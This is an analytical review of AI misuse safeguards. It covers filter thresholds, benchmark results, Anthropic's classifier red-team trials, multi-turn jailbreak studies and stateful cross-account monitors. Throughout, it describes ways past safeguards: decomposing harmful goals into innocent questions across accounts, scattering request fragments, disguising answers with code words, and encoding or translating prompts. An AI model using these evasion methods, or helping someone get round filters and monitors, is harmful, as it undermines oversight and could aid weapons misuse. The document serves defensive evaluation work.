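Llama Guard, a family of filters from Meta, is typical. Each version is a language model that Meta trained further on labelled examples. It receives a prompt and a list of forbidden subjects, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1.

During training, the penalty for each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the filter gave to the correct label. If a request for a robot design is labeled "unsafe" and the filter gives that label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. Training adjusts the filter to reduce the average penalty.

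Suppose the training data contain the same battery question 100 times, once from a robot builder and 99 times from cyclists. The filter has to give all 100 copies the same score, and the score with the lowest average penalty is 0.01, the robot builder's share. More training on those copies can't lower the penalty further.

The operator then chooses a threshold. According to *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), services such as OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails calculate a risk score and compare it with a preset limit. Suppose a company tests its robot filter on 100 robot requests and 1,000 harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches 80 robot requests and blocks 50 harmless prompts. At 0.9, it catches 50 robot requests and blocks five harmless prompts. The company has to decide whether catching 30 more robot requests is worth blocking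 45 more harmless prompts. But no threshold can block the robot builder's battery question and allow the cyclists', because both get the same score.

Published error rates therefore depend partly on the threshold. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. WildGuard, another downloadable filter, wrongly flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. With a lower threshold, Llama Guard 3 might have come closer to WildGuard's figures. A third filter, Aegis, had higher rates of both errors than WildGuard, and a different threshold alone can't explain that.

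Results also depend on the test material. Google's ShieldGemma flagged only 3.8% of harmless items in *Safety-Flag* but missed half of the harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma models instead blocked harmless content much more often than they missed harmful content. A company that relied on either benchmark could find that the filter makes very different errors on its own customers' prompts.

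Developers may also have trained filters on the public prompts that researchers use to test them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable filters on 1,445 prompts. The best filter classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly, but all ten did worse on novel attacks than on prompts from public benchmarks.

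### Missing information or poor training?

Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3 could recognise an attack from a single prompt. Their harmful prompts came from the BSD questions, which guarded models refuse. The harmless ones came from WMDP, an older collection of questions on hazardous subjects that guarded models almost always answer. They applied the same attacks to both collections, either splitting questions into parts or rewording them. For each attack, the filter had to distinguish the prompts made from BSD questions from those made from WMDP questions.

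They then gave the filter a fifth of the prompts from each attack as training examples. The table shows its AUC before and after. The last two columns convert each AUC into the share of harmful prompts the filter would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. This conversion is rough because it assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width.

| Prompts | AUC before training | AUC after training | Caught before | Caught after |
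|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded requests | 0.71 | 0.89 | 6% | 28% |
| Decomposed questions | 0.60 | 0.76 | 2% | 9% |

Training raised the AUC by a similar amount for both attacks, so poor training explains part of both failures. But even after training on the attack it faced, the filter remained much worse at recognising decomposed questions, as we would expect if those prompts contained less information about the attacker's goal.

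The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to missing information. A larger filter or more examples might have raised the score above 0.76. GPT-5 answered fewer than half of the parts that were meant to look harmless in the attack on BSD, so many probably contained clues that a capable model could recognise. The attacker model was small, and a better one might leave fewer clues. Brown and colleagues also found that dividing a question into more parts made the parts look more harmless, as measured by a language model's activations.

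The choice of harmless prompts made the task unusually hard. A filter could easily tell the BSD prompts from questions about poetry, but one that flagged every biology question would be useless to biologists. Both groups also used reworded prompts, so rewording couldn't help a filter identify attacks. It can help in normal traffic, because ordinary customers rarely write prompts that look like jailbreaks. The 0.71 result may therefore understate how well Llama Guard 3 would pick out reworded attacks there.

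GPT-4.1 produced the BSD questions by rewriting WMDP questions, so a trained filter might have learned to recognise traces of that rewriting instead of harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* proposes checking for this kind of problem by training a classifier on several datasets and testing it on one that was left out entirely.

### How many flags does an attack raise?

Glukhov and colleagues counted flags per attack, because an attack consists of several prompts and one flag may be enough to draw attention to it. They selected biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 flags when asked in a single prompt, then used the same filter to check the prompts and answers during each attack. A typical attack had six exchanges. The table gives the average number of flags per attack.

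| Attacker model | Attack | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Decomposition | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | PAIR | 0.13 | 0.58 |

With Mistral as the attacker, decomposition raised about a third as many flags as PAIR in biology and about a seventh as many in chemistry. An average of 0.34 flags per attack means that at least 66% of the decomposition attacks raised none, even though the filter would have flagged every original question.

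The attacker model made a large difference. In biology, PAIR with Llama raised fewer flags than decomposition with Mistral, but it leaked an average of only 0.28 nats, compared with 0.95 for decomposition. An attack can therefore avoid the filter partly by requesting little useful information. Decomposition with Mistral also raised few flags, but not for this reason, since it leaked more than PAIR did with the same model (0.43 nats).

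These counts include no harmless users. The filter raised 0.34 flags per attack, and if it also flagged one in three conversations with biology students, a flag would be no evidence of an attack.

Kothamasu and colleagues report a similar count for computer tasks. They gave three newer downloadable filters, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, each step of their divided tasks on its own. Each filter rated about 97% of the steps harmless. If flags were independent across steps, each filter would have flagged at least one step in about 17% of six-step tasks. However, the researchers ran this check to confirm that the steps looked harmless, as intended, so the 97% does not estimate how often filters miss steps that real attackers write.

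### Rephrasing and Circuit Breaker

A defender can also change the prompt or use a model that reacts differently to it. *The Trojan Knowledge* compares Llama Guard 3 with several such defences placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One uses a neutral language model to rephrase each prompt before the target receives it, and another makes small changes to characters and spacing. Both are meant to break attacks that depend on exact wording.

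Llama Guard 3 substantially reduced the success of PAIR and other attacks that ask for the forbidden content. Rephrasing the prompt or making small changes to it helped only a little, mainly against an attack that relies on particular patterns of text. None of these defences did much against decomposition. Rephrasing a question about batteries doesn't change what it asks, so the answer is just as useful to the robot builder.

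Some attacks even succeeded slightly more often with a defence in place. Wei and colleagues suggest that rephrasing may have made strange prompts look more normal, and that a refusal from Llama Guard 3 may have led the attacking program to try other approaches.

Circuit Breaker, a 2024 method, did best against CKA-Agent. It retrains a model so that internal activations associated with harmful output lead to a refusal or incoherent text. Wei and colleagues couldn't retrain Gemini, so they put an existing Circuit Breaker model in front of it as a filter. The defence therefore relied on that second model's response to each prompt and had no access to Gemini's activations.

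The Circuit Breaker model's better result may mean that training on internal representations helps a model detect faint signs of harm that Llama Guard 3 misses, or that the Circuit Breaker model refused more questions of every kind. The comparison measured attack success but not the effect on harmless users, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Wei and colleagues still consider the protection far from satisfactory.

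Detectors can also use the target model's activations. Anthropic found that a simple probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the target's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining the target's final layer produced a detector that outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the target's size.

### What counts as a commercial guardrail

The "Commercial LLM Guardrails" in the subtitle of *The Trojan Knowledge* were mostly the models' trained refusals, rather than filters that companies sell. The defences added in front of Gemini were research methods and Llama Guard 3, which is free to download. Brown and colleagues and Glukhov and colleagues also used Llama Guard 3.

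Researchers choose downloadable filters because they can retrain them, obtain their exact scores and repeat the test years later, whereas a vendor can change an online service at any time. But the results don't automatically apply to OpenAI Moderation, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or Google Model Armor, or to filters that developers build for their own models, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

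### Vendors' products and disguised text

OpenAI Moderation has the clearest independent results. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave it 1,879 harmful requests, and it caught 76.6%. They then disguised each request in ten ways, including encoding, translation and role-play, and the rate fell to 39.2%. Llama Guard 3's rate fell from 81.6% to 57.5%. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 0.90% of 2,000 harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 0.13%.

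*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on a different collection of jailbreaks. OpenAI Moderation caught 33% to 40% of the prompts, depending on the target model, and Llama Guard 4 caught 68% or 69%. Counting an attack as detected if OpenAI Moderation flagged either the prompt or the answer hardly changed its detection rate. OpenAI Moderation flagged 36% to 39% of TAP attacks and 40% to 54% of PAIR attacks.

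Both teams were promoting their own filters, so they had some incentive to show that existing ones fail. The jailbreaks in the second study also targeted older models with weak refusals. Prompts might need more disguise to get past a stronger model, which could make them harder or easier for a filter to recognise.

Yang and colleagues built a filter that decodes or translates a disguised request before Llama Guard 3 checks it. This raised the detection rate from 57.7% to 76.2% without any retraining. Training Llama Guard 3 on a tenth of the disguised prompts raised it to 92.3%, and both changes together raised it to 94.1%, with a false alarm rate of 1.12%. The harmful requests were already in the prompts, so these gains suggest that Llama Guard 3 had missed them because of poor training rather than missing information.

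The gain might be smaller against unfamiliar disguises, because training and testing used the same underlying requests and the same ten methods. The harmless prompts were also in plain English, so the false-alarm rate doesn't cover customers who send encoded text for innocent reasons.

Published figures for the Azure, Amazon and Google filters conflict. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, reports that all three blocked between 95% and 97% of its test prompts. In a test by NeuralTrust, which sells a competing filter, Google's product caught 92.0% of jailbreaks from one public collection, Amazon's 82.8% and Azure's 78.4%.

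*Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* reports far lower detection rates: 27.9% for Azure, 10.7% for Google and 5.7% for Amazon. This leaderboard, which ranks a filter from GuardionAI first, tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email. Prompt injection is related to jailbreaking, but a product can detect one well and the other poorly. Amazon and Google also let customers adjust the sensitivity of their filters, so two testers can get different results from the same product.

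A filter can also rank well on the leaderboard with a threshold that would be impractical in use. GuardionAI's filter caught 84.6% of the attacks but flagged 16.3% of harmless prompts, while Azure's flagged 2.4%. The published figures imply that more than half of the test prompts were attacks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, GuardionAI's filter would block about 163 harmless prompts for each attack it received, and Azure's would block about 24. Most companies would probably raise the threshold on GuardionAI's filter, which would then catch fewer attacks.

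*BELLS-O* (2026), an independent benchmark, tests 28 systems from 17 providers for detection, false alarms, speed and cost. The systems include OpenAI Moderation and Azure's general text analysis, which is a different function from Prompt Shields. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which describes an earlier benchmark from the same project, found that several specialised products did worse than general language models asked to classify the same prompts. However, the general models in *Safety-Flag* flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average, so a company that replaced its filter with a general model might block many more customers.

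Less evidence supports Prompt Shields. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Azure Prompt Shields* warns that an independent evaluation in 2025 found large gaps in Prompt Shields and similar services when attackers adapted to them. The page advises developers to treat it as one of several layers of defence.

### No public test on decomposed questions

None of these product tests used decomposed questions. There appears to be no public test of how OpenAI Moderation, Azure Prompt Shields, Bedrock Guardrails or Model Armor respond to them. Any figure for how well these products handle decomposed questions would be a guess based on other filters or other attacks.

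The closest evidence concerns fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads examples to train a model further. An attacker can try to weaken the model's safeguards with examples that each look harmless. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran several such datasets through OpenAI Moderation, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset it flagged some examples, but none of the 1% that the attacker had added. The product can therefore miss harm spread over many items, but the test used training examples rather than questions, so it doesn't give a detection rate for decomposition.

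Vendors' filters might do better than Llama Guard 3 on decomposed questions that still contain clues to the harmful goal, because the vendors may have more data and computing power. They would face the same limit as Llama Guard 3 on questions that contain no clues. Researchers could estimate how often each case occurs by sending the filters both decomposed questions and ordinary customers' questions on the same subjects.

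## Red-team trials of safeguards in deployed systems

In a red-team trial, people see what gets blocked and change their approach, whereas benchmark prompts are fixed. Suppose a filter blocks 190 of 200 benchmark jailbreak prompts. An attacker who works out what the other ten have in common can write many more like them, and the filter's 95% score doesn't show how long that would take. Red-team trials therefore often report effort, such as the hours or attempts people needed to find a jailbreak that works across many questions.

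Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed harmful information out of a model on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Their main concern is people without expertise, who need help at many stages of a long project and can't tell which answers are wrong. A method that works on one question in ten would therefore be of little use to them.

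### Written rules and two filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, start from written lists of harmful and harmless subjects. For chemical weapons, the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found that the harmless list was essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

A language model without refusal training then writes questions on every subject in the lists, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps some in known jailbreaks, so that the filters learn to recognise the content in many forms. Another program generates new attacks, including some that run over several turns. To reduce false alarms, the developers also add harmless prompts written by contractors. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the lists and generate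 new training data without waiting to collect real examples.

The input filter learns to block harmful requests. It also learns to block prompts that set up a private code with the model, because the output filter couldn't decode an answer written in that code.

The output filter's task is harder because it must decide whether to stop an answer before the answer is complete. After each token, it predicts whether the whole answer will be harmful. If the threshold is 0.6 and three successive tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the answer stops at the second token, whatever the third score is. Sharma and colleagues therefore treated the highest score up to each token as the filter's prediction during training, which worked better than using each token's score separately.

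### Thousands of hours on a prototype

For the first trial, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on this (90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400).

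No participant got answers to all ten questions, even when answers counted with only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers needed similar detail to count, no participant got more than six. One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but a fault in the surrounding software had caused it by letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. A benchmark of the classifiers alone would have missed this fault.

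If participants found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average of one per 1,500 hours, a trial of 4,700 hours would find none about 4% of the time. Finding none is therefore decent evidence that such jailbreaks were rarer than one per 1,500 hours. But hours from different people don't simply add up, because a hundred people who each try for an hour may never get as far as one expert who works for a hundred hours.

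The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then built a system that needed less computing and was aimed at chemical weapons. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. These attempts came from an automated benchmark, whereas the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype.

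### Waiting for the answer

Later testers found two ways around the paired filters. They got past the input filter by scattering pieces of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless text and having the model put them together. They got past the output filter by having the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing sensitive names with innocent ones.

These tricks made the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult four-option science questions, using two attacks that combined the tricks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected that attackers could find versions that reduced accuracy less.

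The exchange classifier checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer as the model writes it, with the conversation so far as context. When a model has to reassemble a scattered request, its answer often looks like a decoded message, which the classifier has learned to block. The classifier can also read any instruction to disguise the answer, such as one to call motors "muffins".

The final system adds a probe on the model's activations, and training it raised a further difficulty. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every point. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph about batteries, after which one describes a robot and the other an electric bicycle. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared paragraph towards 50%, although the paragraph is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight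 each point in the answer by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

weight at point t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all points

Here z is the probe's raw score, averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't trigger a block. If a harmful answer has raw scores of −3, −3 and 4, the last gets 99.8% of the weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for rating the battery paragraph harmless. In a harmless answer, the most suspicious point also gets the most weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

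This works well when the harm appears later in the same answer. It helps less against decomposition. The probe learns to treat text as harmless if it becomes harmful only with more context, and an attacker who asks about batteries in one conversation supplies the rest of that context elsewhere.

### One universal attack in 226,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems, including their own version of the older paired filters. Participants now had eight target questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six questions, and as universal if it got them to all eight. Computing use is relative to the older system, and the last column gives the share of real traffic that each system refused or would have refused.

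| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Participants reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks of the paired filters. The only one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants found none for the two-stage system during the paid trial, but outside experts later broke it. Testers spent about 1,740 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours.

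The exchange classifier's rate of high-risk jailbreaks was less than half that of the paired filters, but the two systems had only 15 such jailbreaks between them. If both had been equally easy to break, chance would have produced a gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about a quarter of the time. The evidence that the final system improved on the two-stage one is weaker still. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, so finding one doesn't show an improvement. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the trials.

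The case for exchange classifiers therefore rests partly on their mechanism, which closes much of a known gap in the older design. The trials are consistent with an improvement, but the evidence on cost is much firmer. If the paired filters added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as Sharma and colleagues' system did, the final system adds less than 1%.

Changes in design don't explain most of the fall in refusals from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the same paired design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the plain exchange classifier.

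### Pieces that never meet in the conversation

Exchange classifiers can catch a forbidden request scattered in pieces because the target model puts the pieces together, so the request or its answer must appear in the exchange, even if disguised. In a decomposition attack, the attacker combines the answers elsewhere, so neither the forbidden request nor its full answer appears in the exchange.

An exchange classifier may do better if all the questions are in one chat, because it can use the earlier turns as context, but it can't connect questions from separate chats. The target models in *The Trojan Knowledge* usually kept answering even when they had the earlier turns as context.

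The trial results also give little indication of how the system would handle decomposition. Cunningham and colleagues graded each answer against a checklist and required it to satisfy half the items. For a robot design, an answer about batteries might satisfy one item and an answer about motors another, but neither would reach half by itself. Their definition of a universal jailbreak also requires the model to give harmful detail in its answers. An attacker could therefore get past every safeguard with harmless-looking questions and assemble a complete design without this counting as a universal jailbreak.

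### Cisco's conversations

Researchers at the networking company Cisco obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (July 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The article also gives success rates from 8% to 88% across 15 models, and its headline links the 88% to biological weapons.

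That range matches the results of *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a general test that Cisco had published in May. The test covered a wide mix of material, including hate speech, profanity and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Success varied greatly by subject. Across all 15 models, two of 54 attacks involving bomb threats succeeded, compared with 46 of 75 involving murder. The overall average is therefore no guide to the rate for biological weapons, which Cisco doesn't appear to have published separately.

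Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 470 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The table gives success rates as percentages for some of the 15 models.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0 | 43.5 |
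| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

Conley and Chang conclude that a model's resistance to single prompts doesn't reliably predict its resistance to longer attacks. The table supports this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. An attacker with several turns could always begin with the best single prompt, so extra turns alone can't explain why Nova Lite's rate fell by 35 points. The two tests must also have differed in their goals or methods. The comparison between the two versions of Grok is cleaner because the test was the same and only the reasoning setting changed.

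The multi-turn rates give the share of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of conversations with at least one success could therefore be anywhere from about 11%, if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, to about 54%, if no conversation had more than one. An attacker would care more about that share than about the published rate.

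Conley and Chang used Cisco's existing labels to count successful attacks without regrading them, and they do not report how much of the labelling people did and how much was automatic. They also chose many prompts for their likelihood of success, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary attackers succeed. Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject, since the findings inform its guardrail product, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026).

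Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters and other controls that a finished product may add, so their results mainly concern trained refusals. This is the most important limit on applying their results to deployed systems. A system like Cunningham and colleagues' might have stopped many of the same conversations, at least on the few subjects it covers.

### Safeguards on the models of late 2026

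Safeguards matter more now because they can be the only difference between a public model and a restricted one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards could use much the same abilities as an approved Mythos user.

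In its system card for Fable 5, which reports tests of the model, Anthropic says that the model's cybersecurity classifiers pass flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An attacker whose requests the classifiers flag still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 provides. An attacker using decomposition would get Fable 5's answers to the questions that looked harmless and Opus 4.8's answers to the rest.

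*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, after a jailbreak report led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good result for a known method, but it is closer to a benchmark score than to a red-team result, because an attacker who finds the method blocked will try to change it.

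The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 gives a broader but less precise assessment. Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5, widened the safety margin for cybersecurity, which also blocks some harmless uses, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The strength of that last finding depends on how hard testers looked and whether they would have recognised such a jailbreak. They can easily recognise a prompt that unlocks everything, but they could miss an attack split into ordinary questions from several accounts.

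Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also red-teamed versions of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

A developer can also restrict a whole subject instead of trying to infer what a user wants. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August, it continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's first filter checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, and passes those that do to a classifier that uses more compute. The first stage of Anthropic's newer system, by contrast, already checks for signs of a jailbreak. A harmless-looking biology question would therefore always reach OpenAI's second classifier, but that classifier would still have to detect a problem with it.

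Blocking the whole subject would stop that question, but it would also block honest users. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

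## Experiments with defences that look beyond one prompt

A provider can give its safeguards more evidence, such as an account's earlier questions or similar questions from other accounts, instead of blocking whole subjects. Researchers have also tried to disrupt the attacker's search or to guarantee how many attacks a monitor stops in time.

### Keeping an account's most suspicious questions

Brown and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 on examples of decomposition attacks, but its AUC on decomposed questions was still only 0.76. They then built a stateful monitor that evaluates users instead of single prompts.

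The retrained Llama Guard 3 gives each new query a harmfulness score. The monitor stores up to 30 of each account's highest-scoring queries across all conversations. A language model then reads the stored queries together, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless. The system refuses further requests from users labelled harmful.

Suppose a robot builder uses the same account for recipes, holiday plans and the robot. The questions about batteries, torque and sensors score slightly higher than the rest, so they stay in the store and the language model receives them together, even though the builder asked them weeks apart.

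With Llama 3 70B as the language model, the AUC rose from 0.71 when classifying single queries to 0.86 when classifying users. With the much smaller retrained Llama Guard 3, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. If the scores of attackers and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless users would catch about 21% of attackers at an AUC of 0.86 and 12% at 0.79. The larger model probably gained more because the final step involves working out what a set of questions has in common, whereas Llama Guard 3 is designed to classify one exchange at a time.

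A filter that is weak on single prompts can be much more accurate when its scores are averaged over several. Suppose an attacker sent only five decomposed questions, and a filter with an AUC of 0.76 made independent errors on them. Averaging the five scores would give an AUC of 0.94. The simulated attackers also sent harmless queries, and a filter's errors on related questions are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain was smaller.

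Precision, the share of flagged users who are attackers, fell for every classifier when harmful queries made up a small fraction of an attacker's traffic. The stateful monitor still did better than a filter that checked each query on its own.

As in the single-prompt test, the harmless users asked only about hazardous subjects, so most real customers would be easier to clear.

The monitor also depends on the provider tracing a user's queries to one account. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could use several accounts, but argue that each new one takes effort to set up and may require another payment method or identity check. They add that switching between accounts can itself look unusual.

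### Connecting requests from different accounts

The same researcher led a follow-up study, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The team built a monitor that compares requests from all accounts as they arrive, so it doesn't need an attack's requests to come from a single account.

An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Another model converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system adds the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. A language model then reviews the related requests together if the new request is suspicious by itself or if its cluster contains several moderately suspicious requests from different sessions.

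Clustering reduces the number of comparisons the system makes for each new request. If a service sorted a million earlier requests into a thousand clusters, the system would need a thousand comparisons instead of a million. In the experiment, the monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers split computer-security tasks among AI agents in separate accounts and mixed the resulting conversations with harmless ones. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor detected 65.8% of attacks while wrongly blocking 1.5% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-positive rate detected 55%. When set to detect 85% of attacks, the new monitor wrongly blocked 4.3% of harmless conversations and the ordinary one 9.0%. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

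The improvement was moderate, and it shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. On a public service, attacks are presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so the advantage could be smaller still.

Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to get past it. The researchers were surprised that it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused versions of the same prompt in new sessions and accounts. Grouping by similarity is therefore well suited to defending against prompt-optimisation attacks.

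Clustering suits the robot builder's questions less well, because a question about batteries for a robot is more like a cyclist's question about batteries than like the builder's own question about torque. The fragments in the computer-security test apparently had more in common. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that their method works only when fragments leave enough related evidence to form a cluster.

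### Grouping questions by purpose

Liao and colleagues trained an embedding model to overcome this problem. Their model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, learned from sets of questions that serve the same goal. In its basic form, this kind of training compares one question with several candidates, only one of which has the same goal, and applies a penalty:

penalty = −ln(exp(s_match) / sum of exp(s) over all candidates)

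Here s is the similarity between the question and a candidate, and s_match is the similarity between the question and the candidate with the same goal. Suppose the builder's battery question has a similarity of 2 to the builder's torque question and 3 to a cyclist's battery question. The penalty is then 1.31. If training changes the similarities to 4 and 1, the penalty falls to 0.05. Over many examples, the model learns to place questions close together when someone might need their answers for the same project.

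When a new question arrives, the defence uses these embeddings to retrieve the closest earlier questions from other sessions. A general language model then reads the group, infers the likely task and decides whether it is harmful.

IntentAlign-MiniLM has 22 million parameters, but it beat general embedding models more than 25 times its size. For reworded test questions, its ten closest results included 65% of the other questions with the same goal, compared with 59% for the best general model.

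The number of retrieved questions mattered more than the choice of retriever. With the specially trained retriever, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 49.5% of the questions that belonged to harmful goals when given one retrieved question, and 76.5% when given five. With five questions from the best general retriever, it recognised 70.3%, about six points lower.

Better retrieval would hardly have helped further, since Llama recognised 77.5% when Liao and colleagues gave it five questions known to share the goal. A larger model, Qwen3 14B, recognised only 58.5% with the purpose-based retriever, although fewer of its flags were wrong.

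About 91% of Llama's flags were correct, but that figure depends on how common harmful goals were in the test. If half the questions had harmful goals, the false-positive rate was about 7%, which would be far too high for a public service.

Liao and colleagues also hid the test questions among 50,000 real user queries. The closest result had the right goal 95.7% of the time. When they added questions that looked similar but served other goals, the rate fell to 77.2%. Real services get many such questions, for example from cyclists. In the hardest version of the test, retrieval did worse on the harmful goals it is meant to catch (51% to 62%, depending on the retriever) than on harmless ones (88% to 96%).

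The defence depends on the provider keeping a searchable bank of past queries that includes the attacker's other questions. If the bank covers all users, the system might combine a cyclist's question with strangers' questions about motors and sensors and wrongly infer that the cyclist is building a robot. Liao and colleagues warn of this kind of error and present their method as a way to choose cases for closer examination rather than a complete defence.

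### Flagging an attack at the right time

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested when monitors flag misuse as well as whether they detect it. Timing matters because a correct flag is of little use once the attacker has finished. They ran 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 AI agent transcripts, covering decomposition attacks and prompt injection.

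Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. Suppose the rules forbid building robots and ordering parts that only robots use. An agent answers questions about batteries, announces at message 20 that it will order a robot controller, and sends the finished design to a workshop at message 40. A monitor gets credit if its first flag falls between messages 20 and 40. A first flag on a battery question at message 5 is early, and one at message 41 is late.

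The table shows results on decomposition for four monitors that used the model Gemma 4. The last two columns give the best result each monitor could achieve while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| All messages so far, taken together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
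| Agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

A monitor with an AUC of 0.95 can still often fail to place its first flag in the window. Even the monitor with the best timing placed it there on only half of the harmful transcripts. That figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same transcripts they tested on. Choosing it on separate transcripts lowered such scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

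Almost all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that the monitors often reacted to preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The second monitor in the table often flagged the user's message just before the window opened, so its 17% makes it look worse than it is.

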